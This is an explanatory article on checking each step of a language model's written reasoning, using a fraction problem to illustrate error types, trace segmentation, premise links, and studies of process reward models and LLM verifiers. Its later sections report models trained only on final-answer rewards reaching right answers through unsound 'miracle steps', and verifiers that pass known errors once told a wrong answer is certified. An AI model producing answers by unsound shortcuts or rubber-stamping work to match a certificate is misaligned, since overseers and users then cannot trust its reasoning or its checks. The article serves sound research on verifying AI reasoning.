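# Step-by-step checking of language model reasoning: probabilistic chains and verifiable sub-tasks

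## What are the steps of a model's answer, and what can go wrong in one?

Step-by-step checking is a family of methods for judging each step of the reasoning in a language model's answer, not only the final result. A language model is a program that continues text. Developers train it on a very large body of writing to predict the next *token*, which is a word or a piece of one. It answers a question by repeatedly picking a token and adding it to the text, basing each choice on all the text so far. The model can do this without showing any working. If asked how many apples a cafeteria has if it had 23, used 20 for lunch and then bought 6, the model may give only a number.

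Models often do better when they write some working first. A *chain of thought* is the intermediate reasoning that a language model writes before or with its answer. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) found in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* that a few worked examples in the prompt could get large models to produce one. In their cafeteria question, the bare answer is 27, which is wrong. The answer with working takes 20 from 23, adds 6 to the remaining 3 and gets 9, which is correct. Developers have since built the practice into their products. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes "reasoning systems" that use extra computing power on intermediate steps before they give a final answer, with particular gains in mathematics, coding and science.

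Part of the explanation is that a transformer, the network design behind most current models, does a fixed depth of computation for each token, and some problems need more consecutive operations than that. Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) argue in *Measuring AI Reasoning* that written steps offer a way round this limit, because the model can write down a partial result and use it in later computation. But extra tokens alone do not seem to be enough. When Wei and colleagues had models write a row of dots instead of the working, accuracy was about the same as with no working at all.

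Because the working is in words, a reader can treat it as an argument and check it like one. You, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Soundness Guarantees in LLM Reasoning Chains*, supply most of the vocabulary. A *claim* is a statement that can be true or false. *Base claims* come from the question or the accompanying context, and the checker accepts them as starting premises. *Derived claims* are the ones the model adds; each has to follow from the base claims and from derived claims before it, and the last of them is the conclusion. A *step* is whatever stretch of the output the checker treats as one unit, so it may assert one claim or several, and it can be as small as one equation or as large as a whole proof. The *trace* is the complete written solution, meaning all the steps and the final answer. (Whether the model really reached its answer by way of those steps is a separate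 question. An argument on paper is good or bad however it got there.)

### A fraction, solved rightly and wrongly

*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) includes a school algebra problem, shown on the screen that human labellers used to mark model solutions. The denominator of a fraction is 7 less than 3 times the numerator, and the fraction is equivalent to 2/5. What is the numerator? The problem contains two base claims, one about the denominator and one about the fraction's value. You et al. use a faulty solution to this problem, adapted from an example in Lee and Hockenmaier's survey *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces* (2025). The table shows it beside a correct solution.

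| Step | Correct chain | Faulty chain | Fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Let the numerator be x | Let the numerator be x | none |
| 2 | The denominator is 3x − 7 | The denominator is 3x − 7 | none |
| 3 | x/(3x − 7) = 2/5 | x/(3x − 7) = 3/5 | ungrounded |
| 4 | 5x = 6x − 14 | 5x = 9x − 20 | invalid |
| 5 | x = 14 | x = 5 | propagated error |

Substituting 14 back into the fraction confirms the correct chain: the denominator comes to 35, and 14/35 is 2/5. Substituting 5 gives 5/8.

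Step 3 of the faulty chain is *ungrounded*, meaning that it is inconsistent with the context. The model miscopied a number but made no faulty inference, so a checker who couldn't see the question would find nothing wrong with the equation.

Step 4 is *invalid*, meaning that it does not follow from the step before. Cross-multiplying x/(3x − 7) = 3/5 gives 5x = 3(3x − 7) = 9x − 21, but the model wrote 9x − 20. The checker can't find this error by comparing the step with the question, and has to redo the multiplication. Lee and Hockenmaier illustrate the difference between ungrounded and invalid steps with a wrong date. "Albert Einstein died in 1965" is ungrounded if the query gives 1955 as the year of his death, and invalid if earlier steps give his birth year as 1879 and his age at death as 76, since those two figures add up to 1955.

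Step 5 correctly derives 4x = 20, and then x = 5, from 5x = 9x − 20, but the answer is wrong because that equation was already wrong. This is a *propagated error*, a step that follows correctly from earlier steps but inherits a mistake from one of them. *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math Reasoning with LLMs* (Mukherjee, Chinta and colleagues, 2025) calls this an accumulation error, and calls a mistake that a step introduces itself a native error.

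The three labels can overlap. Step 4 has a slip of its own, but it also starts from the miscopied 3/5, so correcting the 20 to 21 would not fix the solution. The model would then get x = 21/4, which is correct for the miscopied problem but not for the original. Mukherjee and colleagues give the native error precedence in such cases, counting a step as an accumulation error only if it is logically valid and at least one of its premises is incorrect. That rule is sensible for labelling, but for repairing the answer it matters more that the first error was in step 3.

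### Following from the premises, and being true

A *sound step* agrees with the context, follows from its premises and does not depend on any unsound step. In the faulty chain, only steps 1 and 2 are sound. The definition is recursive because a step's soundness depends on the soundness of the steps it uses, so a checker must judge step 3 before step 4, and step 4 before step 5.

A step seldom rests on every step before it, so a mistake spoils the steps that use it but not necessarily every later step. Mukherjee and colleagues define a step's premises as a set of earlier steps that is enough to verify it but would no longer be enough if any one were removed. By that definition, step 5 has one premise, step 4. Suppose the model had added, just after the miscopied fraction, that the denominator is smaller than three times the numerator. That remark would depend only on step 2, so it would be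 sound despite the error just before it.

A claim that follows from its premises is *entailed* by them. Entailment is strict in algebra but looser in ordinary language. *Explaining Answers with Entailment Trees* (Dalvi, Jansen et al., 2021) adopts an older working definition, on which a text entails whatever "a person would typically infer" from it. You et al. allow for this looseness by scoring entailment from 0 to 1. For example, if Sarah has put on her running shoes and stretched by the sidewalk at sunset, the claim that she is going for an evening run might score about 0.85. You et al. call a chain *hard-sound* if every derived claim scores exactly 1 against everything before it. Few long chains of ordinary prose would meet that standard, so they go on to estimate soundness by degrees.

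A claim is entailed if it follows from its premises, whether or not it is true. In the fraction problem, x = 5 follows from step 4 but is false of the fraction in the question. If the model had written x = 14 at that point, perhaps because it had seen the problem before, the claim would have been true but would not have followed. Many other claims are neither supported nor refuted by their premises. You and colleagues give the example "Sarah lives in Philadelphia", which premises about running shoes neither entail nor contradict. A verdict of "does not follow" is therefore weaker than a verdict of "wrong", and the claims an entailment checker rejects are not necessarily false.

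Logicians usually reserve "sound" for arguments whose premises are true. You et al. leave the accuracy of the base claims to an external check and ask only what follows from them. A model that reasons correctly from a false document therefore produces a chain they would call sound, though its conclusion may well be false.

A sound step can still fail two further criteria that Lee and Hockenmaier list, coherence and utility. A step is *coherent* if the earlier steps have prepared the reader for it. If the correct chain jumped from x/(3x − 7) = 2/5 straight to x = 14, the step would be valid, because x = 14 follows from the equation, but incoherent. They admit that this judgement is subjective, and annotators of different datasets have disagreed about which obvious steps a solution has to spell out. A step has *utility* if it helps to reach the correct answer. For example, the remark that the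 denominator is smaller than three times the numerator is sound but doesn't help to find x.

### What a check would yield

An *outcome check* evaluates only the final answer. A *step-level check*, also called a process check, gives each step its own verdict or score. The *verifier* is the person, language model, trained scorer or program that does the checking. Two kinds of trained scorer are common in the literature. An *outcome reward model* (ORM) scores a whole solution and is trained on whether final answers are correct, while a *process reward model* (PRM) scores each step.

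An outcome check compares the faulty chain's answer, 5, with the reference answer, 14, and marks it wrong. The result would be the same if the working had been perfect up to the last line, or if there had been no working. Outcome checks are nonetheless the normal way to measure progress. As Nwadike and colleagues point out, official announcements of new models report reasoning ability mostly as the share of final answers that match. An ORM can score a solution without the reference answer because it is trained to estimate whether a solution is correct. If it works well, it gives this solution a low score, but that is one number for the whole solution, and the reader still has to find the mistake.

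A good PRM would give high scores to steps 1 and 2 and a low score to step 3, identifying where the first error occurs (*localisation*). It is less obvious how to label the steps after that, and researchers have chosen differently. Lightman and colleagues had their labellers stop at the first incorrect step, partly to keep the comparison with outcome checks simple and partly to limit the cost of labelling. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, asked annotators for the first major mistake, then labelled that step and all later ones incorrect. The two rules give the faulty chain these labels.

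| Step of the faulty chain | Lightman and colleagues | Uesato and colleagues | Mukherjee and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | positive | correct | correct |
| 3: x/(3x − 7) = 3/5 | negative | incorrect | native error |
| 4: 5x = 9x − 20 | no label | incorrect | native error |
| 5: x = 5 | no label | incorrect | accumulation error |

You and colleagues warn of a fourth possible result. A language model that judges steps 3, 4 and 5 together may pass step 5 because it follows from step 4. That verdict is right if the verifier's task was to check the algebra of each line, but it is a serious miss if the task was to find claims that a reader can rely on. So a report that "step 5 is correct" means little unless the reader knows which task the verifier had. The distinction hardly matters in a five-line sum, since everything after step 3 has to be discarded anyway. In a long trace with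 several independent lines of reasoning, the rule of Uesato and colleagues would discard sound steps that never depended on the error, while a line-by-line check would accept unsound steps that did.

### Where the ideas came from

In 2021 Dalvi and colleagues published 1,840 *entailment trees* for school science questions. Each tree leads from known facts through intermediate conclusions to the answer, and a second person reviewed the individual steps. In January 2022 Wei and colleagues introduced chain-of-thought prompting, which led ordinary language models to write out something like such a derivation, which could then be checked. In November 2022 Uesato and colleagues ran what they describe as the first comprehensive comparison of process-based and outcome-based feedback on a natural language task, using grade-school word problems. In May 2023 Lightman and colleagues studied harder mathematics,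 using about 800,000 human labels on individual steps. OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023) describes process supervision as rewarding each correct step of reasoning instead of only the correct final answer.

### Two things called decomposition

Researchers use the word "decomposition" for two operations. One is cutting an answer the model has already written into steps, which a person or a program does so that the steps can be checked. The other is dividing a task into *sub-tasks* before anyone has done it. For the fraction problem, one call to a model might turn the question into an equation, a second might solve the equation, and a third might substitute the solution into the original fraction and compare the result with 2/5.

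The distinction is slightly less clear for chain of thought, because the model splits up the problem as it writes. Wei and colleagues list this as an advantage, since a model can spend more computation on a problem that needs more steps. But the whole problem stays in the model's context while it writes, so at step 4 of the faulty chain it could, in principle, have picked up the 2/5 from the question.

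That may no longer hold when the sub-tasks are separate. If the first call passes on only x/(3x − 7) = 3/5, the second cannot compare the equation with the question, and it will return a wrong numerator however carefully it solves. But each sub-task can have its own check. A check in the third call would show that the proposed numerator does not give 2/5, and the call could send the work back. Dividing a task can therefore make the answer better or worse.

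Where we divide a finished answer into steps affects the check, even though it doesn't change the answer. For example, if a checker treats steps 4 and 5 of the faulty chain as one unit, it gives a single verdict on both a miscalculation and a piece of correct algebra.

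## How is each step matched to a part of the output?

Before a verifier can reject step 3, someone has to decide which words make up step 3. The fraction problem came already divided into five lines. Suppose instead that the model had written its faulty solution as a paragraph:

> Let the numerator be x, so the denominator is 3x − 7 and x/(3x − 7) = 3/5. Cross-multiplying gives 5x = 9x − 20, hence x = 5.

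The same passage can contain one step, two or five, depending on whether a step is a paragraph, a sentence or a claim. *TRACES* (2026) compares ways of dividing up reasoning traces and finds no consensus in the literature on what a step is.

Matching steps to text takes four operations. The checker first splits the output into stretches, then extracts the claims in each stretch, leaving out remarks that assert nothing, such as "let me try substitution". Next it lists the premises that each claim uses. Finally, it records a pointer from each claim to the words it came from, so that a reader can find an unsound claim in the original. For the miscopied fraction, the record would contain the equation x/(3x − 7) = 3/5, links to the two claims before it and to the question's 2/5, and a pointer to the end of the first sentence. Many checkers stop after the first operation, so the verifier must also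 identify the claims and premises.

### Choosing the boundaries

The easiest method is to split the output at line breaks. According to *Reasoning Jury* (2026), the vast majority of published work starts a new step at every blank line. *Revisiting the Uniform Information Density Hypothesis in LLM Reasoning* (2025) cites Lightman and colleagues, whose human labellers worked on steps separated by line breaks, in support of this practice, but says that direct validation is limited.

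*Revisiting Complete Reasoning Traces for Post-Training* (2026) includes a small test of whether blank lines mark changes in the train of thought. Three language models voted on 200 blank lines from each of two collections of traces, and found a change at 33.5% of them in one collection and 28.0% in the other. When the same models compared the beginning and end of a single step, they found a change in only 2.5% and 1.0% of cases. So the text between two blank lines usually stays on one subject, but about two-thirds of blank lines fall in the middle of a thought. The test didn't count claims, and a paragraph on one subject can contain several.

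Splitting the fraction paragraph at blank lines would give it a single verdict. Splitting it at full stops would give it two verdicts, but the miscopied fraction would share a step with two sound claims. In other traces, splitting at full stops makes the steps too small, since a step in mathematics often takes several sentences. *Diverse Alternative Reasoning Traces for Hard Math Problems* (2026) points out that splitting at line breaks can also break up a sentence that runs over several lines. *Reasoning Jury* treats a blank line as a step boundary only if it follows sentence-ending punctuation, which helps with code and long algebra.

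A language model can place the boundaries instead. In *Diverse Alternative Reasoning Traces for Hard Math Problems*, a program first cuts the trace at punctuation and line breaks, and a model then decides which fragments begin a new step, without rewriting the text. *Apriel-Reasoner* (2026) lets a model copy out the pieces but requires that they reproduce the original exactly when joined in order, which a program can verify. Both methods keep each step matched to an exact part of the output. However, they require an extra model call and are somewhat less repeatable, because another model may cut the same trace elsewhere.

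A developer can also ask the answering model to number its own steps. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues, 2026) gave physics questions to three leading models, with instructions to put one logical operation under each number and to show unit conversions and algebra explicitly. Everyone can then identify a step by its number. But this works only for answers that the checker requests, and a model told to show every conversion may write a different solution than it otherwise would. It may also put two operations under one number. *StepWiser* (2025) trains a model to divide its reasoning into chunks as it writes, using examples in which each chunk has a single purpose. A new chunk starts when, for example, the reasoning moves from solving for a variable to verifying the answer.

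Reasoning can also be divided by labelling each sentence with its function. Li, Fan and colleagues (2025) did this in *Schoenfeld's Anatomy of Mathematical Reasoning by Language Models*, adapting a scheme that Schoenfeld had developed from recordings of people thinking aloud while working on mathematics problems. The adapted scheme has eight labels, including planning, implementing (carrying out the calculation), exploring and verifying. GPT-5 matched the human label on 86% of a 7,067-sentence test set, then labelled 410,991 sentences from 15 models. In the traces of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, 36% of the text was implementation, 9% exploration and 10% verification.

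A checker could use such labels to skip sentences like "let me check that again". But a label does not show what a sentence claims or what it relies on, and a checker that skipped all exploration would miss any false statements in it. The clauses of a sentence may also have different functions. *ReasoningFlow* (2026) splits such sentences and adds labelled links from each piece to the earlier pieces it uses, carries out or evaluates.

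### When a second model rewrites the answer

Cutting up the first sentence of the fraction paragraph can't produce three statements that each make sense alone. In practice, a second language model usually rewrites the sentence, so the verifier may end up checking that model's work instead of the original reasoning.

*Justified or Just Convincing?* (Zhu, Truong and colleagues, 2026) includes instructions for a model to rewrite answers in several ways. The paper studies which explanations help readers tell right answers from wrong ones. The rewrites were not intended for step-level checking, but the instructions illustrate the problem well. One version requires the model to turn an answer into numbered steps, each with exactly one calculation, factual claim or deduction. If the original skips a calculation or an assumption, the model must "add it as its own numbered step". The same instructions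 forbid it to add new reasoning or change any values. It is hard to see how a model could always obey both requirements.

Suppose the original had jumped from x/(3x − 7) = 3/5 straight to x = 5. The rewriting model would have to supply the missing line, but correct algebra gives x = 21/4. To keep the original's conclusion, the model would have to invent a faulty line such as 5x = 9x − 20, and the verifier would then report a miscalculation that the original never contained. The model also receives the question, so it might instead silently change 3/5 back to 2/5, and the verifier would then pass a step that the original got wrong.

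The numbered version did not help readers much either. Zhu and colleagues scored how well an explanation supports correct judgements, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On grade-school problems, the numbered version lowered this score by 0.017 to 0.047 for the three models they tested. On harder problems, the effect was mixed. The raters were language models, and the score does not measure how often the rewriting added or repaired a step.

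Another of their prompts has a model list the claims in an answer so that each can be understood without the full context. "Hence x = 5" might become "The numerator of the fraction is 5". The new sentence is easier to check against the question, which plainly contradicts it, but without the "hence" it no longer shows that the model derived the value from an equation. The prompt requires a numbered list with no pointers to the original words. Zhu and colleagues restore the context by giving the verifier the whole response along with each claim.

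Summaries carry a similar risk. Wu, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *OPV*, summarize a long trace without its recalculations and abandoned attempts, then have their verifier check the summary, because the shorter text is easier for experts and verifiers to follow. They ran the verifier on an existing dataset and used the summaries already in it to save money. Experts reviewed 50 of the solutions the verifier flagged and upheld 44 of the flags. Two of the other six solutions were correct, but their summaries had introduced logical gaps.

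It helps to restrict what the rewriting model may do. *Beyond Input Understanding* (2026), which converts traces into graphs, has the model stay close to the trace's own formulas, preserve its level of detail and add no missing proofs. Even with these restrictions, each extracted claim should appear beside the exact text it came from, so that when a verifier rejects the claim, a reader can check whether the error was in the original trace or introduced by the rewriting.

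### Linking each claim to its premises

You and colleagues write a chain as base claims C₁ to Cₙ followed by derived claims, each of which the model generates from everything before it:

Cₙ₊ₖ = LLM(C₁, …, Cₙ₊ₖ₋₁)

This correctly describes how the text was produced, but the premise set it suggests, all earlier text, is a poor choice for checking. Most of the earlier text is irrelevant to any one step, and Mukherjee and colleagues cite evidence that unnecessary context makes language models worse at word problems. Earlier text may also contain mistakes. After step 3 of the faulty chain, the premise set would include both the question's 2/5 and the model's 3/5, and in strict logic anything follows from a contradiction. One error would also make every later step count as wrong, as it does under the labelling rule of Uesato and colleagues.

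Mukherjee and colleagues therefore link each step only to its premises and call the result a *premise-augmented reasoning chain*. Here is the faulty fraction solution in that form, with the two base claims from the question added as B1 and B2.

```
B1: denominator is           1: numerator is x          B2: fraction
3 × numerator − 7              |           |            equals 2/5
        |                      |           |                 |
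        +----------+-----------+           |                 |
                   v                       |                 |
      2: denominator is 3x − 7             |                 |
                   |                       |                 |
                   +-----------+-----------+-----------------+
                               v
                      3: x/(3x − 7) = 3/5
                               v
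                        4: 5x = 9x − 20
                               v
                           5: x = 5
```

Drawing the arrow from B2 to step 3 takes some judgement, because the equation doesn't follow from B2. The arrow records that step 3 was evidently meant to use B2. If the checker leaves the arrow out, the verifier has nothing to compare 3/5 with, and the miscopied number may pass.

Step 3 also needs its premises together, since the equation doesn't follow from B2 alone or from step 2 alone. *Reference-Free Evaluation of Reasoning in Open-Ended Question Answering* (2026) notes that conclusions in ordinary prose often rest on several observations at once, and tests sets of earlier segments instead of single ones.

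Mukherjee and colleagues compared two ways for a model to find a step's premises. It can read the chain so far and name them all at once, or it can consider each earlier step separately and decide whether that step is a premise. The second, pairwise method needs many more model calls, and it tended to include indirect premises, such as step 3 when step 5 relies on step 4 and step 4 relies on step 3. On correct solutions to grade-school problems, GPT-4o found 99% of the premises with the pairwise method, but only 75% of those it named were right. When it named them all at once, it found 94%, and 89% of those it named were right.

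For their main experiment, the researchers had Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, solve problems from four mathematics collections, and took 50 solutions with correct answers and 50 with incorrect ones. GPT-4o also inserted errors into correct solutions and adjusted the later steps to match. OpenAI's o1-preview then supplied the reference labels for premises and errors. Two of the researchers checked 71 samples and disagreed with 4 of o1-preview's premise labels and 5 of its error labels.

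Larger models were good at finding premises. GPT-4o recovered 94% of the reference premises on the grade-school collection GSM8K and 90% on MATH, a set of competition problems, although only 69% of those it named on MATH were in the reference. Mukherjee and colleagues care more about the missing ones, since an extra premise does not make a step unverifiable. (That sits a little awkwardly with the argument that irrelevant text does harm.)

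They then compared verifiers that saw the whole solution so far with verifiers that used only the premises they had found themselves. These are the percentages of steps that each verifier labelled correctly in GSM8K solutions with wrong final answers:

| Verifier and context | Correct steps | Native errors | Accumulation errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B, all earlier text | 96.8 | 60.9 | 12.0 |
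| Llama 3.1 70B, premises only | 88.8 | 75.3 | 57.5 |
| GPT-4o, all earlier text | 95.8 | 48.2 | 13.2 |
| GPT-4o, premises only | 94.2 | 55.1 | 44.9 |

The verifiers tended to call steps correct when they saw the whole text, and they missed most of the inherited mistakes. GPT-4o's accuracy, averaged over correct, incorrect and doctored solutions, rose from 68.5% to 79.8% on GSM8K and from 66.5% to 76.5% on MATH when it used premises. The change could make a weak verifier less accurate. Llama 3.1 8B fell from 60.2% to 54.9% on MATH, and the share of steps it accepted in correct GSM8K solutions fell from 92% to 65%.

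But the comparison changes more than the context. With full context, the verifiers chose among four labels in response to one prompt. With premises, they checked for miscalculations and inconsistencies in separate prompts, and the method then searched along the links for accumulation errors. Some of the jump in the last column must come from that search, which requires the links.

### How large should a step be?

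*Beyond Context Length* (2026), which reconstructs derivations from evidence, defines a step as an inference that establishes exactly one new result. By that definition, the fraction paragraph has four steps, or five if naming the numerator x counts as a result.

Larger steps make errors harder to locate. If a verifier correctly rejects the paragraph's first sentence, the reader still doesn't know whether the fault lies in the denominator or in the fraction. Splitting the text into smaller steps removes context needed to check them. "Hence x = 5" can't be checked without the equation before it, and the equation means little unless the reader knows what x stands for. *SafeRBench* (2025), a benchmark for the safety of models' reasoning, instructs its annotating model not to split at every sentence or bullet point, and to merge neighbouring pieces that serve the same purpose. Premise links make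 small steps more workable by restoring the missing context, but only if the links are right.

How we divide an answer into steps also affects any score based on counting steps, even though the answer stays the same. In the faulty chain, two of the five steps are sound, or 40%. If we merge steps 4 and 5, the score is 50%. If we treat each of the paragraph's two sentences as a step, the score is zero, because the first sentence contains the miscopied fraction and the second depends on it. Percentages of sound steps from two studies are therefore comparable only if the studies divided the text in the same way.

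### Abandoned attempts, corrections and missing steps

A long trace rarely proceeds in a straight line from question to answer. Suppose the model gets x = 5, substitutes it and gets 5/8, then identifies an error in how it copied the question, starts again with 2/5 and gets 14. It is unclear whether step 3 should count as an error.

Yeadon and colleagues label the earliest step that asserts something false, even if the model later corrects it. They don't count an abandoned approach as an error, but they do count any false statement made while trying it. *Beyond Input Understanding*, by contrast, follows the trace's final conclusion and ignores false starts, so the miscopied fraction would not appear in its graph. Wu and colleagues' summaries likewise omit assumptions that the model has overturned.

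Each rule suits a different purpose. Someone who wants to rely on the answer 14 can ignore a mistake that the model has withdrawn, as long as the final argument uses nothing from the abandoned attempt, but someone studying how often a model misreads questions needs to count it. *ReasoningFlow* supports both uses because its links can mark a later remark as a judgement on an earlier step while keeping that step in the graph.

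Implicit steps cause a different difficulty, because there are no words for the pointer to point to. Yeadon and colleagues do not count an omitted derivation as an error merely because the justification is incomplete. If the model leaves out a derivation and the next statement is wrong, the error belongs to that statement. In a solution that jumps from 3/5 to x = 5, the jump would count as one faulty step if the model had copied the fraction correctly, and nobody would have to guess which slip lay behind it. (Proof assistants, which are programs that check formal proofs, don't tolerate such gaps, but someone first has to translate the prose into a formal language.)

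### Do experts agree on which step is wrong?

Yeadon and colleagues tested their scheme before the main study, which asks whether a verifier finds more errors in reasoning when it knows the right answer. Six annotators independently marked 18 numbered solutions to six physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions. This is how often pairs of annotators agreed:

| Judgement | Pairwise agreement |
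|---|---|
| Whether the final answer is correct | 0.930 |
| Whether the solution contains an error | 0.859 |
| Which step contains the first error, within one step | 0.643 |
| Which step contains the first error, exactly | 0.434 |

The steps were already numbered, so the annotators could not have disagreed about where each step began and ended. When they discussed the results, they disagreed most about how to treat exploration, and the rules described above came out of that discussion. The annotators also rated the coherence of each solution, but 92% of the ratings were the same, and the researchers dropped the question.

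Eighteen solutions is a small sample, but the main study's results were similar. In that study, physicists marked 174 solutions, and two language models produced a separate set of labels through a structured debate. The two sets agreed on whether there was an error in 79.3% of the solutions that both covered. Where both named a faulty step, they named the same one 51.4% of the time, against 15.1% by chance. Mukherjee and colleagues had much less disagreement, with 5 objections in 71, but their problems were easier and they were reviewing existing labels, which are easier to accept than to arrive at independently.

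Given these figures, a verifier that names the same step as one physicist 45% of the time may be about as good as a second physicist, and we can't tell from the score how many of the remaining cases are the verifier's mistakes. Human agreement isn't a strict upper limit, since several experts can settle a disputed case better than one. Yeadon and colleagues did adjudicate their disputes, with the source of each proposed label hidden, but the lead author's decisions set the label for 42 of the 237 solutions, so a verifier's exact-step score depends partly on those decisions.

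Detecting an error and locating it need separate scores. Wu and colleagues tested their verifier on their own benchmark, without reference answers. It was 83.1% accurate at detecting whether a solution contained an error, 78.2% at locating the error to within one step, and 71.9% at identifying the exact step. The corresponding figures for gpt-oss-120b, a larger general model, were 75.6%, 66.8% and 57.9%.

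Allowing a margin of one step reduces the penalty for borderline cases, but the amount of text that margin covers depends on where the solution is split into steps. In the five-step fraction solution, where the first error is at step 3, a verifier could name step 2, 3 or 4 and be marked correct.

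## What does checking each step find that checking the final answer misses?

Suppose a model copies the fraction problem correctly and gets as far as 5x = 6x − 14. It then writes −x = 14, which should be −x = −14, and concludes that x = 14, which doesn't follow. The two sign errors cancel, so the final answer is right. An outcome check passes this solution, while a step-level check should reject it at −x = 14.

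There are four combinations of answer and reasoning:

| Answer | Reasoning | Outcome check | Step-level check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Sound | Passes | Should pass |
| Right | Unsound | Passes | Should reject and name the step |
| Wrong | Unsound | Rejects, with no location | Should reject and name the step |
| Wrong | Sound | Rejects | Should pass |

Sound reasoning from true premises can't lead to a false conclusion, but it can lead to an answer that is marked wrong, as in the last row, if the question is ambiguous or the reference answer is wrong. Yeadon and colleagues dropped a question about metal fatigue whose reference answer assumes 10 million load cycles. One million is an equally standard choice, and a model that chose it would have been marked wrong without making a mistake.

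Checking each step finds errors that checking the final answer misses only when the answer is right but the reasoning is unsound. When both are bad, it adds only the location of the error. How useful it is for finding missed errors depends on how often models reach right answers through unsound reasoning, and on whether verifiers detect the flaws.

### How a bad argument reaches a right answer

Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, collected right answers with unsound reasoning from a small model that they had trained with rewards for correct final answers only. Four annotators examined its solutions to competition mathematics problems and sorted the flaws into six kinds:

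| Kind of flaw | Example | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Neglected precondition | Divides by x without checking that x isn't zero | 34 |
| Numerical coincidence | Crosses out both sixes in 16/64 and gets 1/4 | 22 |
| Overgeneralisation | Tests n = 1, 2 and 3, then asserts the rule for every n | 21 |
| Miracle step | Writes the right value after working that doesn't lead to it | 21 |
| Unverified assumption | Assumes that a triangle is equilateral, which happens to be the case in question | 18 |
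| Irrelevant error | Finds x = −5 instead of 5 when the question asks for the absolute value | 15 |

Some of these flaws are more serious than others. A teacher might take off one mark for the unchecked division, but a miracle step, such as writing x = 14 after the miscopied fraction, leaves the answer with no argument to support it.

To find out where miracle steps come from, Mang and colleagues made the model answer without showing any working and looked at its 64 most likely answers. These included the right answer for 33% to 73% of problems across the collections. In one collection, every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 64 random guesses would include the right one about 6% of the time. The right answer was among the 64 for 83% of problems on which the model had produced a miracle step, compared with 63% of problems with other kinds of flaw. The model may have memorised some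 of these answers in training and written them down when its derivation failed, although Mang and colleagues describe the link as a correlation.

Solutions that reach the right answer through unsound reasoning can badly distort a measurement of ability. When the researchers gave the model 1,024 attempts at each problem in a 2024 competition, it found at least one sound solution to only 26.7% of the problems, as judged by Gemini 2.5 Pro. The share with at least one right answer was 31.2 percentage points higher.

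### Giving the verifier the right answer

Yeadon and colleagues designed their main experiment to test whether verifiers catch errors that don't show in the final answer. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each answered 79 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam. Of the 237 reasoning traces, 130 had a right answer and no error, 83 had a wrong answer, and 24 had a right answer but an error in the working. The researchers did not plant any of the errors.

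Eight language models, ranging from Qwen3-32B to Fable 5, then acted as verifiers. Each had to decide whether a trace contained an error and, if so, name the first faulty step. The prompt contained either no reference answer, an answer described as unverified, or an answer certified as correct. The prompt with the certified answer also included a warning that a right answer can follow an earlier false step. In a further condition, the verifier gave a verdict before seeing the certified answer and could then revise that verdict.

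The main measure was *balanced accuracy*, which is the average of two shares: the share of faulty traces that a verifier flags (its *recall*) and the share of clean traces that it passes. Guessing scores 0.5. Recall alone would be misleading here, since DeepSeek V4 Flash flagged 97% of the faulty traces without the answer, but only by flagging nearly everything. Its balanced accuracy was 0.525. *Exact localisation* is the share of faulty traces for which the verifier named the right step. These are the averages over the eight verifiers:

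| What the verifier saw | Balanced accuracy | Exact localisation |
|---|---|---|
| One step at a time, no reference answer | 0.614 | 0.196 |
| Whole trace, no reference answer | 0.637 | 0.261 |
| Whole trace, unverified answer | 0.712 | 0.291 |
| Whole trace, certified answer | 0.796 | 0.379 |
| Whole trace, certified answer after a first verdict | 0.783 | 0.418 |

The certified answer raised balanced accuracy from 0.637 to 0.796, but this doesn't necessarily mean that the reasoning was checked better. A program that ignored the working and flagged every trace whose answer differed from the reference would score 0.888 on the same data. It would pass all 130 clean traces and flag 83 of the 107 faulty ones, but it would miss the 24 faulty traces whose answers match the reference, which are the ones the experiment was about.

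The verifiers' improvement was largely of this kind. With the certified answer, their average recall on wrong-answer traces rose by 0.299. On the right-answer traces with an error, it changed by −0.083 (95% confidence interval −0.196 to +0.030). That is no evidence of improvement, and with only 24 traces it doesn't establish a decline either. Without the answer, Qwen3-32B had been barely better than guessing. With it, Qwen3-32B could flag a wrong-answer trace just by comparing the trace's final answer with the certified one, and it flagged 96% of them, almost as many as Fable 5 at 99%.

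The verifiers' revisions followed the same pattern. After the answer was revealed, they flagged 93.8% of the wrong-answer traces they had first passed, but only 18.0% of the right-answer traces with an error that they had first passed. They also withdrew an extra 19% of their correct flags on right-answer traces, compared with verifiers who only had a chance to reconsider.

### Swapping the certificate

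Traces with wrong answers may differ from those with right answers in other ways, such as the kind of error they contain, so the comparison above can't show what the verifiers were responding to. Yeadon and colleagues therefore ran a second test with seven of the verifiers, keeping each trace fixed and changing only the answer that the prompt certified.

For 82 traces with a wrong answer, they told the verifiers that the trace's own wrong answer was correct. In the fraction problem, this would mean telling the verifier that the numerator is 5 and asking it to check the chain that ends in 5. The working and its errors were the same as before, but the share of traces flagged fell by 0.659 (95% confidence interval 0.602 to 0.711). It was then 0.389 lower than when the verifiers had no reference answer.

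Verifiers even passed errors that they had already found. In 177 cases, a verifier working without the answer had correctly identified the faulty step. The verifier passed 98 of these traces when the prompt certified the trace's own wrong answer, but only 2 when the prompt certified the true answer.

The researchers also ran the swap in the other direction. For 50 clean traces, they certified a wrong answer that another model had given to the same question, and the share of traces flagged rose by 58 percentage points. Of the 199 new flags, 165 were for a step in the middle of the working, where the reference labels show no error. So a verifier can report an error in a specific intermediate step when the only problem is that the final answer doesn't match the certified one.

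Stronger verifiers were affected too. Fable 5 flagged 83% of the wrong-answer traces without a reference answer, but only 19% when the prompt certified their conclusions as correct. Yeadon and colleagues concede that deferring to a certificate isn't necessarily irrational, because a reliable one is good evidence that something in the trace is right or wrong. They object to how people read the scores. A verifier that was given the answer during testing may do much worse where nobody knows the answer, and an evaluation that always supplies the answer won't reveal this.

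### Finding the step, and working one step at a time

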